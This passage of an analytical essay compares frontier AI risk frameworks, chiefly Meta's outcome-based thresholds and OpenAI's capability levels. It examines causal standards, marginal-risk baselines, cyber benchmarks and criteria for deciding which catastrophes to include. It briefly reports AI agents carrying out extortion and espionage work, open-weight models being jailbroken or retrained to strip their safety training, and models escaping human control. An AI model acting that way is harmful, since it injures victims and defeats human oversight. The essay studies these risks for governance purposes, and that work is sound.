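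Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not any specific danger. A threshold based on it might catch risks that nobody has thought of, which is useful if the main worry is that people will lose control of very capable systems. It would be a poor way to decide whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, because a small model trained on the right chemistry data could be more dangerous than a larger one that predicts text better. Even this proposal is meant to prevent an outcome, loss of human control, but linking the measurement to that outcome takes many more steps of reasoning.

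### Two thresholds in sequence

The Frontier Model Forum connects these approaches by describing most frameworks as having two thresholds. A model reaches the first, an "enabling capability threshold", if it has an ability that could make extreme harm possible without further safeguards. The developer then applies the second, an "acceptable training or deployment threshold", to decide whether it can safely train or release the model with safeguards in place. The Forum also calls this second threshold "outcome-focused".

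On this view, OpenAI's High and Critical levels belong to the first step, and its judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk belongs to the second. Meta's enabling capabilities, such as PhD-level proficiency in biology, also belong to the first step, and its three risk levels to the second. The companies differ in which step they centre their frameworks on and describe in most detail.

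The frameworks are less neatly divided than the Forum's account suggests. Meta assigns a risk level before it adds safeguards and then assesses the risk again, so its levels are not purely a test of residual risk. DeepMind's phrase about expected harm puts an outcome into the first step. But the Forum is right that neither step is enough on its own. A developer has to consider outcomes to decide when safeguards are good enough, and it needs to identify capabilities so that it has something to test.

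The Forum also finds that threat modelling works best when done in both directions. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might help cause it, which is a good way to find the capabilities that matter. They can also start with something that models do well and ask how people might misuse it, which may reveal a catastrophe that no one had considered.

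The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) takes a similarly mixed approach. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of model capabilities, and may add other measures such as propensities or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A developer that prefers to start from outcomes would therefore normally still have to define its tiers partly in terms of capabilities.

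In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and Californian law. Its announcement describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), so the new document did not replace that framework's High and Critical levels.

### How much risk is too much

A developer can name an outcome and a capability without stating how much risk it would accept. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI looked for statements of acceptable risk in 12 companies' frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they gave quotations and reasons for every score.

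Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the industry's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores are low, but the benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience. The scores also reflect companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do.

One group of criteria concerned risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. OpenAI scored 16% for setting a risk tolerance, and the assessors found that its capability thresholds were not explicitly tied to one. OpenAI does specify a severity, the death of "thousands of people", but not what probability of that harm would be too high.

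Like every other company in the assessment, Meta scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Version 2 of its framework came out after the assessment but has the same gap, because it refers to a "material factor" in a catastrophe rather than giving a probability. An outcomes-led framework begins with a list of catastrophes the company wants to prevent. This list may look like a limit on risk, but the company still has to decide how small the remaining chance of those catastrophes must be.

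### What each company fixes first

Both approaches involve outcomes, threat models and capabilities. They differ mainly in which of these a company fixes first and which it may revise to fit. Meta fixes the outcome, so if its experts find a new route to it, they can add a capability to the tests without changing the outcome. OpenAI uses a threat model to choose a capability level, then fixes that level. If the threat model changes, the published level stays in force until OpenAI revises it.

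Suppose software companies became so good at fixing flaws that a model that finds zero-days could no longer help anyone cause a catastrophe. Meta could give the model a lower rating under its existing rules, because the threat scenario would no longer succeed. Under OpenAI's definitions, the model would still be Critical if it could find and exploit the flaws. OpenAI could conclude that the model needed fewer safeguards, or change the definition.

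If the most dangerous attacks turned out to depend on persuading employees to install malicious software, Meta could start testing for that skill straight away. A model with the skill might not meet the wording of either of OpenAI's cyber levels, although OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could still ask for further research.

Meta's approach is more flexible in both cases, but the flexibility makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to its commitments. OpenAI publishes its threshold definitions, so anyone can compare a changed definition with the old one. Meta keeps some of its enabling capabilities secret, so it could stop testing for one without outsiders noticing. This matters because Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened published commitments without clearly explaining why.

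## The dual-use argument and the test of what a model causes

A rating that can fall when the world changes makes sense only if a capability alone is a poor guide to danger. When Meta (2025) published the first version of its framework, it took this view, writing that people can use advanced capabilities for good or harm and that starting from outcomes would avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone".

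Meta argued that the same capability can help or harm people, and that anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe also needs materials, skills and further steps that the model does not supply. It concluded that a developer that looks only at capabilities will overestimate the risk and hold back useful models. The 2026 version no longer gives this argument as a reason for starting from outcomes, although its cyber rules still discuss dual use.

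### Helpful and harmful uses

The dual-use premise is clearly true of finding software flaws. A model that finds a flaw in a web server helps the company trying to fix it as much as the gang trying to break in. The premise is less true of some other capabilities. Millions of people have good reasons to ask a model about cell biology, but very few have a good reason to ask how to make a pathogen spread more easily. A developer can therefore avoid part of the problem by defining the dangerous capability narrowly, without starting from outcomes.

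Dual use is mainly a reason to control who can use a capability. A developer can let approved security teams use a model to look for flaws and refuse the same request from strangers. It loses that option once it releases the weights, because attackers can download them too. Meta wrote in 2025 that it intended to continue releasing models openly, so the dual-use argument was weakest for the kind of release Meta preferred.

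### The other things an attacker needs

The second premise is also true, though its importance depends on the attack. Meta mentions computing power, restricted materials and laboratory facilities as barriers to misuse. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, since an expert explanation is of little use to somebody who cannot get the material. But a cyberattacker may need little more than a computer and an internet connection.

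AI models can also take over steps that once needed a skilled person. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them within a month. In the other, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group.

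A model's contribution can be large even when other barriers remain. Suppose that an attack requires a working design, the right materials and a way to avoid detection, and that a group's chances of managing these are 10%, 10% and 50%. If the chances are independent, the group succeeds 0.5% of the time. If a model raises the chance of a working design to 90%, the overall chance rises ninefold to 4.5%, though the attack will still probably fail.

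Now suppose that a new supplier raises the group's chance of obtaining the materials to 50%. The group would succeed 2.5% of the time without the model and 22.5% with it. The model now adds 20 percentage points of risk instead of 4, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

Meta's argument is weakest for models whose weights have been released. Meta wrote in 2025 that if a model did not uniquely enable an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, then "we know" that nobody could use the model to cause it. At most, Meta would know this for the tools and materials available on the day of the test. If new ones make a catastrophe easier to cause, Meta can retest and restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a similar point about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese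 open-weight model. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model remains easy to jailbreak, and users can weaken its safety training further by retraining it.

A developer planning to release weights should therefore ask how long each barrier is likely to last. Control of nuclear material is a fairly good barrier, since no future model can supply the material. A lack of laboratory skill is a much weaker barrier, because the next model might provide the missing advice.

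### How much the argument shows

The conclusion that capabilities can overstate risk follows from the premises, and people who don't share Meta's interests also accept it. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, the same capability may pose manageable risks in one context and intolerable risks in another. But capabilities can also understate risk, because a model with modest skills may do a lot of harm if it is free and thousands of criminals use it.

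The harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer has to do when a model crosses the threshold. If it has to add safeguards, as at OpenAI, the result is some delay and some refused requests from honest users. The harm would be much greater if the developer had to abandon the model. Meta gave no example of a useful model that a capability threshold had wrongly kept from the public, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

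The argument gives a developer good reason to look beyond capabilities when choosing safeguards. It also leaves the developer with the harder question of how to decide whether a model would help cause a catastrophe.

### Three causal standards

Meta has used three standards to answer this question. In 2025, Meta considered a model critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. It called such a model "an essential controlling factor" and specified that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Lawyers call this a "but-for" test, because the harm would not have happened but for the thing in question.

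Under Meta's 2025 standard, a model received a high rating if it provided "significant uplift", meaning that it significantly improved performance on key capabilities or tasks needed for a catastrophe but did not enable any complete threat scenario. Meta thought the science of evaluation was not yet good enough to set a figure for "significant", so experts and senior managers had to decide whether uplift was significant.

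Since April 2026, Meta has mainly asked whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which means being "a material factor" in the outcome. This is weaker than the but-for test. For example, speeding may be a material factor in a crash even if the icy road might have caused one anyway.

### The Center for AI Policy's objections

*Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) criticized the wording of Meta's 2025 framework three days after Meta published it. The Center, an American advocacy group that wanted binding independent safety evaluations, asked whether a model would still "uniquely" enable a scenario if another model could do the same, or if a small group of human experts could design a bioweapon themselves.

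Meta's definition has a worrying consequence when more than one model could enable the same scenario. If either of two models would be enough, the scenario could still occur if one of them didn't exist, so neither uniquely enables it. Two companies could then release equally dangerous models, and each could cite the other's as a reason not to call its own critical.

Courts have faced this problem before. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have developed cancer anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable, because the but-for test would excuse all of them.

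Meta had a better answer to the question about human experts, because several of its scenarios specify the attacker's skill or the cost of the attack. In one, small groups with low or moderate skills become able to carry out complex biological work. The fact that a few experts could already do this work does not make that scenario possible without AI.

The Center also objected that Meta would test whether a model uniquely enabled a scenario only if early tests showed that the model had all the enabling capabilities. A model that supplied only one decisive step would not get the second test. In the example above, a group that already has the materials and can avoid detection may lack only a working design. A model that provides the design makes the attack possible, even if it can't help with any other step.

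This objection is right about the critical level, because under the 2025 rules a model could supply the last missing piece of an attack without reaching that level. It is weaker at the high level, because a model that greatly improved performance on one key task could still provide significant uplift.

### What changed in April 2026

According to Meta's change log, "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" as the primary standard for both the high and critical levels. This is slightly misleading, since the high level previously depended on significant uplift. A high rating is not obviously easier to reach now. The change is clearer at the critical level, which a model can now reach if developing it further could substantially contribute to a scenario.

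When Meta broadened one of its standards, it also relabelled the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new labels sound less severe, but the actual change is smaller than they suggest, because the 2025 rules already allowed Meta to reduce the risk to moderate and continue.

Meta now uses "uniquely enable" only in the rule for models that become critical through deployment. It kept the phrase "essential controlling factor" but deleted the sentence about the scenario not occurring without this particular model, so it is no longer clear how Meta would rate two models that would be equally useful to an attacker. This matters less than it did, because both models could still be rated high and so need safeguards.

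Meta also dropped the rule that a model must have all the enabling capabilities. One of its harder cyber tests is now whether a model can automate any single step that currently holds attackers back. This largely answers the Center's objection, at least for cyberattacks.

The wording is still vague. Meta's rules on chemical and biological weapons use "meaningfully contribute", apparently to mean the same as "substantially contribute". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticises the industry's use of such words because they invite subjective interpretation and could let thresholds shift over time. Companies can be more precise. Magic, an AI developer, set one of its cyber thresholds at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs. In its 2023 draft framework, OpenAI suggested a figure of more than twofold time savings on key cyber tasks, but it later removed this.

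### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond a baseline. As with uplift, this depends on which other AI models the baseline includes.

It often makes sense to measure marginal risk. Cyberattacks happened long before language models, so it would be odd to blame a new model for all of them. Williams and colleagues say marginal risk is also generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about their probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper with the same title as the OECD post, recommends expressing the increase in risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

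The difficulty is choosing a baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish two kinds in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by allowing only technology from 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used.

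A post-AI baseline rises every time somebody releases a more dangerous model. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success, and developers accept any new model that raises the current chance by no more than a fifth. After ten such releases, the chance could be more than 12%, although every developer followed the rule. If each model could add no more than half a percentage point, the chance could still reach 7% after ten releases. Alaga and Chen warn that each model may look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

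*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns of exponential growth in risk, and rejects judging an open-weight release against the company's previous one. The growth is exponential only if each permitted increase is proportional to the existing risk, as in the one-fifth example. Smaller absolute increases slow the rise in risk but do not stop it.

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. They counted Meta because its framework used the phrase "uniquely enable". Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's score for defining its risk tolerance, partly because its September 2025 framework let it use comparisons with competitors' models to justify deployment.

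*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* goes further and claims that most frameworks measure how far a model "uniquely" enables harm. This seems too broad, since none of the other companies' thresholds it quotes contains the word. But it is reasonable to worry, as the paper does, that companies that compare each model with the last one may come to treat growing danger as normal progress.

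### The baseline in Meta's 2026 framework

Meta's new wording mostly sets the baseline as a world without general-purpose AI. In 2025, Meta could list an outcome only if nobody could bring it about with "existing tools and resources". Dangerous AI models might have counted as existing tools once they were available. In 2026, Meta specified that the comparison excludes access to general-purpose AI, so a catastrophe can stay on the list even after another company's model has made it possible.

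Meta made a similar change to its cyber scenarios. The 2025 versions compared the cost of an attack with the price of services on the black market, which would fall if criminals started using AI. A new model could then look harmless because earlier models had already made attacks cheaper. The 2026 versions avoid this by comparing the cost and time of an attack with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities".

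This fix has two gaps. First, Meta defines "Frontier AI" as a model that Meta is developing, so a literal reader could still include competitors' models in the cyber baseline. Meta probably means frontier models in general, and could easily say so. Second, Meta defines an uplift study as one that compares people who have the new model with a control group that can use textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". Meta could therefore use one baseline to decide which catastrophes matter and another to measure a model's contribution to them.

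A fixed baseline doesn't help much with loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) normally starts by estimating how much risk there would be without language models. It treats loss of control differently because that risk has no such baseline. All of the risk comes from AI, since people can't lose control of a powerful AI system unless one exists.

### Three similar models

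Suppose three companies release models A, B and C, in that order. Without AI, 2 out of 100 attempted attacks would succeed. With any one of these models, 10 would succeed, and using two together is no better than using one. No earlier AI model helped attackers.

| | Model A, with either baseline | Models B and C, compared with no AI | Models B and C, compared with a world that has A |
|---|---|---|---|
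| Chance of success | Rises from 2% to 10% | Rises from 2% to 10% | Stays at 10% |
| Uniquely enable | Unclear, because 2 attacks would succeed anyway | Unclear, for the same reason | No |
| Significant uplift | Yes, if 8 percentage points is significant | Yes, if 8 percentage points is significant | No |
| Substantially contribute | Yes, if a fivefold increase is material | Yes, if a fivefold increase is material | Unclear |

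A strict reading of "uniquely enable" might exclude even model A, since an attack could succeed without it. That would be strange, because A is responsible for eight out of ten successes when it is the only model available. A less strict assessor could call A an essential controlling factor. Once all three models are available, however, A's developer has the same excuse as the developers of B and C, because if it withdrew A, attackers would use one of the other models and the chance of success would remain 10%.

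B is more likely to meet the "substantially contribute" test. If an attacker used B to plan an attack, B could have been a material factor in it even though A would have worked just as well. The same reasoning would make the asbestos mines responsible. But Meta does not explain whether "material" refers to the part a model played or to the risk it added, so an assessor using a post-AI baseline could still decide that B does not meet the test.

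The post-AI baseline can be a loophole, but it correctly attributes eight extra successes to A's release and none to the releases of B and C. Comparing each model with a world without AI attributes eight to each, or 24 in total, which is three times the actual number. If anyone can download A and attackers know how to use it, safeguards on B may prevent very little harm.

But this requires the models to be close substitutes. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers must know about the existing dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from combining it with the new one. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. An attacker may never have heard of A but already have C on their phone. If C's release doubles the number of attempts from 100 to 200, successes rise from 10 to 20, even though the chance per attempt has not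 changed.

A second model can add to the risk of loss of control even if it is no more capable than the first. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, so the existence of the first doesn't justify releasing the second.

The models may also improve gradually. Suppose that A raises the chance of success from 2% to 5%, B raises it to 8%, and C raises it to 10%. A developer that treats an increase of 4 percentage points as significant would pass all three with a post-AI baseline, because the successive increases are 3, 3 and 2 points. With a pre-AI baseline, it would pass A but not B, which is 6 points above the original level. The developer would then detect the increase while there is still time to protect B and C.

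A developer could reasonably use both baselines for different decisions. Comparing a model with a world without AI is better for deciding whether it is dangerous, because the answer doesn't depend on how careless other companies have been. Comparing it with the models already available can then help show how much good a particular safeguard would do. If B's developer wants to use weaker safeguards because A is already public, it should have to show that attackers would use A instead.

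## The durability argument and how Meta's entries held up

A fixed baseline stops a threshold from drifting as other companies release more dangerous models. Meta also wants its thresholds to hold steady as the technology improves, which is one of its main reasons for starting from outcomes. It argues, roughly, that the outcomes people want to prevent change less than the capabilities of AI models, so thresholds tied to outcomes need fewer revisions. The last step, which Meta leaves implicit, is that a policy with fewer revisions is more dependable, because staff can plan around it and outsiders can judge one model after another by the same rule.

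### From "somewhat durable" to "stable and enduring"

In 2025, Meta aimed for "a precise and somewhat durable set of thresholds", because outcomes "tend to be more enduring" than capabilities. In 2026, Meta wrote that outcomes "are more stable and enduring" than the capabilities of any given model, and that it wanted a framework that "remains durable and appropriately scoped". Meta made the claim more confident by dropping "somewhat" and "tend to", and it also dropped "precise". In both versions, Meta adds that the outcomes are not fixed, and it rewrote all three of its cyber outcomes in the same document where it made the stronger claim.

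Both versions compare outcomes with what models can do, which changes fast. But a developer choosing between the two kinds of threshold has to compare outcomes with capability thresholds, which do not change just because models improve. For example, the meaning of OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity did not change when Astra reached it.

OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025 and still seemed to be in force in early December 2026, about 20 months later. Meta rewrote its cyber outcomes after 14 months. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because OpenAI had meant to update its framework sooner, and its definitions may have lasted because it hadn't got round to changing them rather than because they were good.

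Meta's premise is more plausible if it means that the capabilities *needed* for a catastrophe change faster than the catastrophe does. If attackers switch to a new method, for example, a threshold defined by the old method would miss the danger.

### The six original entries

Meta's two versions allow a small test of the premise. In 2025, Meta listed three cyber outcomes and three chemical or biological ones, each with at least one threat scenario and some examples of enabling capabilities. All six are still on the list under their old numbers, and Meta has added outcomes for loss of control.

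| Entry | Outcome in February 2025 | Outcome in April 2026 | Change in scenarios | Change in example capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | Automated break-in to a company-sized network with best-practice protection | Cyberattacks that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss become substantially easier or cheaper | Defences are typical instead of state-of-the-art, and the attack need not be fully automated | Hacking-competition challenges give way to four skills, including phishing and writing malware |
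| Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | The same for popular software in general, if it results in large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | The software need not have best-practice protections | Almost none |
| Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through fraud, extortion and scams | Automating part of a scam can be enough | General skill with websites and tools gives way to moving money and running fake accounts |
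| Chemical and biological 1 | Spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill | The same, with "or" in place of "and" between the two kinds of weapon | One of the two scenarios is new | Laboratory protocols and data interpretation drop out, and knowledge of how to carry out an attack comes in |
| Chemical and biological 2 | Spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known ones, to highly skilled people | The same, with chemical weapons added | Slightly broader | Small changes of wording |
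| Chemical and biological 3 | Development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled people | Identical | Identical | Small changes of wording |

The chemical and biological outcomes barely moved. The only change of any substance was the addition of chemical weapons to the second.

The first cyber outcome changed the most. In 2025 it was a technical feat, the automated compromise of a network with protections such as up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication (a login that takes more than a password). This could happen without anyone suffering any particular harm, so it is close to what OpenAI would call a capability. The 2026 outcome is a harm, and the attacker in the scenario faces only the defences typical for that kind of organisation.

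The change makes the entry stricter in some ways and looser in others. A model that can break into a well-protected network by itself, but whose break-ins do the victims little harm, would have brought about the 2025 outcome but not the 2026 one. Now suppose a second model fails against good defences but helps a gang shut down hospitals with ordinary security, and many patients die. That would count in 2026, though it would not have counted under the same entry in 2025. When Meta announced the update, it mentioned a broader range of risks and stronger deployment decisions but not this rewording, which is also missing from the change log.

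The pattern gives Meta's premise some support, because descriptions of harm seem to have lasted better than descriptions of technical feats. Cyber 3 already described a harm in 2025, and its outcome changed less than Cyber 1's. Meta also added a harm to both entries that had described only a technical feat. But this comparison covers only six entries at one company over 14 months, and Meta does not explain the changes. They would be evidence that technical feats date quickly if new technology had made the old wording obsolete, but only weak evidence if Meta merely decided that it had drafted the entries badly.

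Scenarios and example capabilities changed more than outcomes, as Meta would expect. One of the biological scenarios from 2025 was about small groups carrying out complex laboratory protocols, but the scenario with that number is now about making otherwise low-impact attacks worse. Meta still tests laboratory troubleshooting, according to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), and Muse Spark scored 87.3% on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols. The published capabilities are only examples, so Meta can change them without changing what it tests.

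Cyber 2 fits poorly with the premise that outcomes are more durable than capabilities. Its outcome changed, but its example capability, reliably finding and exploiting flaws in complex real-world code, is practically the same as in 2025.

### General wording lasts longer and decides less

The capability in Cyber 2, finding and exploiting software flaws, probably survived because it is so general. It will matter to attackers for as long as software has flaws. The hacking-competition challenges in Cyber 1 were much more specific, and they lasted for one version. How long an entry lasts seems to depend more on how generally Meta words it than on whether it describes an outcome or a capability.

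If so, capability-led thresholds can be durable too. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction is about as general as Meta's first biological entry, and there is no obvious reason it would become outdated any sooner.

However, general wording makes a rule harder to apply. "AI must not help to cause a catastrophe" would never need revising, but it would not settle any case. Similarly, a law against dangerous driving can stay the same for decades while the speed limits on particular roads change, but a driver who wants to know how fast to go needs the speed limit.

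Meta's rewrite of Cyber 1 made the threshold more dependent on assessors' judgment. Under the 2025 wording, testers could set up a fully patched network and see whether the model got in. Now they also have to judge whether an attack would cause "significant financial loss" and whether the model makes it "substantially" easier. If assessors treated a loss of $100 million as significant one year and required $1 billion the next, the threshold would be ten times higher without any change to the published text.

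Some of Meta's terms also shift without anyone reinterpreting them. If most companies improve their security, "typical" defences get better, and a model needs more skill to succeed in the same scenario. "Best practice" in the 2025 version would have shifted in the same way. This makes sense for a threshold meant to track harm, but it means that the level of skill that triggers the threshold can change even if the wording doesn't.

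Meta's solution is to state outcomes in general terms and tests in precise ones. In 2026 it made the outcomes less precise but added numerical cut-offs to the tests, such as the 75% rule for simple cyber challenges. This division seems sensible, but it means that the outcomes, the durable part of the framework, often don't decide whether a model gets a high rating.

### A test overtaken in about a year

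If the precise parts are at the bottom, they are also the parts that go out of date. In February 2025, Meta's only published example of an enabling capability for Cyber 1 was solving complex "capture-the-flag" challenges as well as a professional. In these challenges, the player exploits flaws in a system to find a hidden piece of text.

By April 2026, professional-level challenges of this kind were among Meta's "simple" tests. One possible source was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from four competitions. Muse Spark, the model Meta launched with the new framework, solved 79.0% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. Since that is an average across categories, the model must have scored above 75% in at least one category. So Meta's newest model had already passed the first cut-off when Meta published it.

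Three months later, Muse Spark 1.1 got 97.0% on the same measure. With a single attempt at each task, it solved 92.9%, up from 65.4% for the earlier model, and the score on the hardest tasks rose from 27.5% to 76.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. Meta concluded that frontier models had "effectively saturated" Cybench, and it now uses the benchmark only to decide whether a model needs harder tests. The benchmark is becoming less useful even for that, because when every new model passes, they all go on to the harder tests.

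Other evaluators have the same trouble. The British government has had to build "progressively harder evaluations" of cyber capabilities since 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026).

This weakens the argument that stable outcomes lead to fewer revisions. Meta did not have to rewrite its outcomes between April and July 2026, but it still had to find new tests and decide what the scores meant, which is most of the work. Any threshold can outlast a test if it doesn't name the test, whether or not it is based on outcomes. OpenAI, for example, made a new version of ExploitBench for Astra without changing its definition of Critical. Meta's framework names Cybench as an example, so the company will probably have to revise that passage too.

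### What a stable outcome is good for

A defender of Meta could reply that developers will always have to replace their tests, and that a stable outcome is meant to give them a basis for justifying the replacements, not to save them work. Without a stable outcome, a developer whose model has passed a test could choose a harder one simply because the model does badly on it, and outsiders couldn't ask whether the new test has anything to do with a specified catastrophe.

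In July 2026, for example, Meta tested for Cyber 2, which covers both discovering and exploiting flaws. Its main test was CyberGym, in which a model reads a description of a known flaw in open-source software and has to produce an input that triggers it. Such an input can do no more than crash the program, which is much easier than taking control of it, so Meta added ExploitGym, in which the model has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

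Muse Spark 1.1 triggered 59.0% of the flaws in CyberGym with one attempt at each, but it solved only 5 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym within two hours. ExploitGym is hard but not impossible, since OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 216 tasks in the same time, although the two companies' set-ups differed. Anyone who compared CyberGym with the wording of Cyber 2 could have seen that the benchmark left out half of the entry.

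The wording of Cyber 1 was useful in a similar way. Muse Spark 1.1 did almost perfectly on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, but it completed only one of ten simulated attacks on networks of several machines, and that one only once in 20 attempts. Solving capture-the-flag challenges was a poor proxy for carrying out a whole attack. Despite the low score on the simulated attacks, Meta decided that it could not rule out a high cyber risk before safeguards. In biology, Meta judged both models by the same outcomes and scenarios, so it could report that the newer one was still high-risk under the first two entries before safeguards.

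I find this reply more convincing than the claim about fewer revisions, but it has limits.

The durability argument works only while the top level, the outcome, stays the same. In April 2026 Meta changed the outcome, scenario and example capabilities of Cyber 1, leaving little of the old entry to compare with the new one. A very general outcome also rules out few tests, because almost any test of hacking has some bearing on financial loss.

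The words "discovery" and "exploitation" exposed the gap in Cyber 2, and they describe a capability. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity contains almost the same words and would have exposed the same gap. So the reply is a good argument for a stable statement above the tests, general enough to outlast them but specific enough to show when a test is missing. That statement could describe an outcome or a capability.

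### Whether fewer revisions make a policy more dependable

Frequent revisions can make a policy less dependable, because each one is a chance for the company to weaken a commitment without explaining why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had done this.

But a policy also has to cover the models it is meant to cover. If Meta had kept the 2025 version of Cyber 1 for the sake of stability, a model that helped criminals attack hospitals with ordinary security could still have fallen outside that entry. The revised entry covers such a model. A company that changes its thresholds every year and explains each change may be easier to rely on than one that keeps the same wording while its assessors change how they interpret it without saying so.

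## The prioritisation argument and the criteria for inclusion

Meta's remaining argument for starting from outcomes is that this helps a developer choose what to work on. No developer can test for every way a model might do harm, because the best tests need experts or volunteers and take a long time. In 2025, Meta wrote that its approach would let it identify the most urgent catastrophes and concentrate on preventing them, rather than spread its efforts across "theoretical risks from particular capabilities" that its own models might never present.

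The premise is true of expensive tests but less true of cheap ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends starting with quick, inexpensive public benchmarks and bringing in expert red teams only if a model scores high enough to cause concern. A developer that works this way can monitor a fairly long list of risks. Meta already tests in stages for the catastrophes on its list, so it could presumably do the same for some that are not.

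Meta dropped the phrase about theoretical risks in 2026. It now claims that starting from outcomes directs effort to the highest-priority risks while allowing systematic evaluation of "emergent, less substantiated risks". This is more careful, because a company can't easily tell in advance which risks will stay theoretical. Meta, for example, added loss of control to its list only in 2026.

### Meta's four criteria

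An outcome has to meet all four of Meta's criteria to be on the list.

| Criterion | What Meta requires | What it keeps off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path to the outcome, with at least one threat scenario that testers can simulate | Disasters that nobody can explain, and disasters that nobody knows how to test for |
| Catastrophic | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm | Most everyday harms, such as a chatbot giving one person bad medical advice |
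| Net new | Nobody can bring about the outcome as described with existing tools, leaving general-purpose AI aside | Harms that the same people can already cause on the same scale and at the same cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the catastrophic effects at once, or the effects are inevitable because there is no feasible remedy | Harms that build up slowly and that people can repair along the way |

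Meta's definition of "plausible" doesn't mention probability, although the word usually means fairly likely. The criterion depends on whether Meta can describe and simulate a route to the catastrophe, so a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance can meet it while a much more likely one that nobody can simulate does not.

Whether an outcome meets the "net new" criterion depends heavily on how Meta describes it, because the description can include the scale, the attacker or the cost. Criminals already attack hospitals, so "a cyberattack on a hospital" is not net new, but "a cyberattack on a hospital by someone with no technical skill, for a few hundred dollars" might be. This flexibility makes sense because AI may do most of its damage by making old crimes cheaper, but it also lets a company make almost any harm count as net new by adding a low enough price to the description.

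The last criterion contains an "or", so it should exclude only harms that are both slow and repairable. But Meta's explanation gives harms that could "unfold gradually or be partially remediable" as examples of what may fall outside the framework, which suggests that either feature might be enough to exclude a harm. A slow harm that nobody can repair would meet the criterion as written but might be excluded under the explanation.

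The four criteria determine which outcomes qualify but don't rank them, and Meta gives no order of priority for the eight on its list. If Meta could fund only one more large study, the criteria wouldn't help it choose between biological weapons and scams. To find the most *urgent* catastrophes, it would also have to compare how likely they are and how much its own work could reduce the risk. Meta does something like this later, when it decides which biological topics a model should refuse to discuss and prioritises those most likely to lead to real harm. The criteria can save effort by filtering outcomes, but this is less than Meta promised in 2025.

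### Four hard cases

Even a new pathogen, which should be the easiest case, may not meet all of Meta's criteria. Meta's third biological entry covers weapons with novel capabilities, developed by highly skilled people. The outcome is clearly catastrophic. It isn't instantaneous, because a disease takes time to spread, but it is irremediable if nobody can contain the disease and vaccines come too late. It is less clearly net new. In Meta's scenario, a model would "meaningfully accelerate" the work of a group with extensive resources. Such a group might eventually succeed without AI, in which case only the speed would be new, and Meta's wording of the outcome doesn't mention speed. Hardly anyone would want Meta to remove the entry for this reason, so Meta probably doesn't apply the criteria strictly.

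Mass scams, which Meta's third cyber entry covers, fit the criteria less easily. One example is pig butchering, in which a scammer spends weeks or months winning a victim's trust before taking their money. An AI system might run tens of thousands of fake accounts at once and launder the proceeds with little human help. The outcome is net new if the cost is low enough. But the losses build up one victim at a time, and some are repairable. Banks can freeze accounts and refund customers, and the police can close a scam centre before it reaches more victims.

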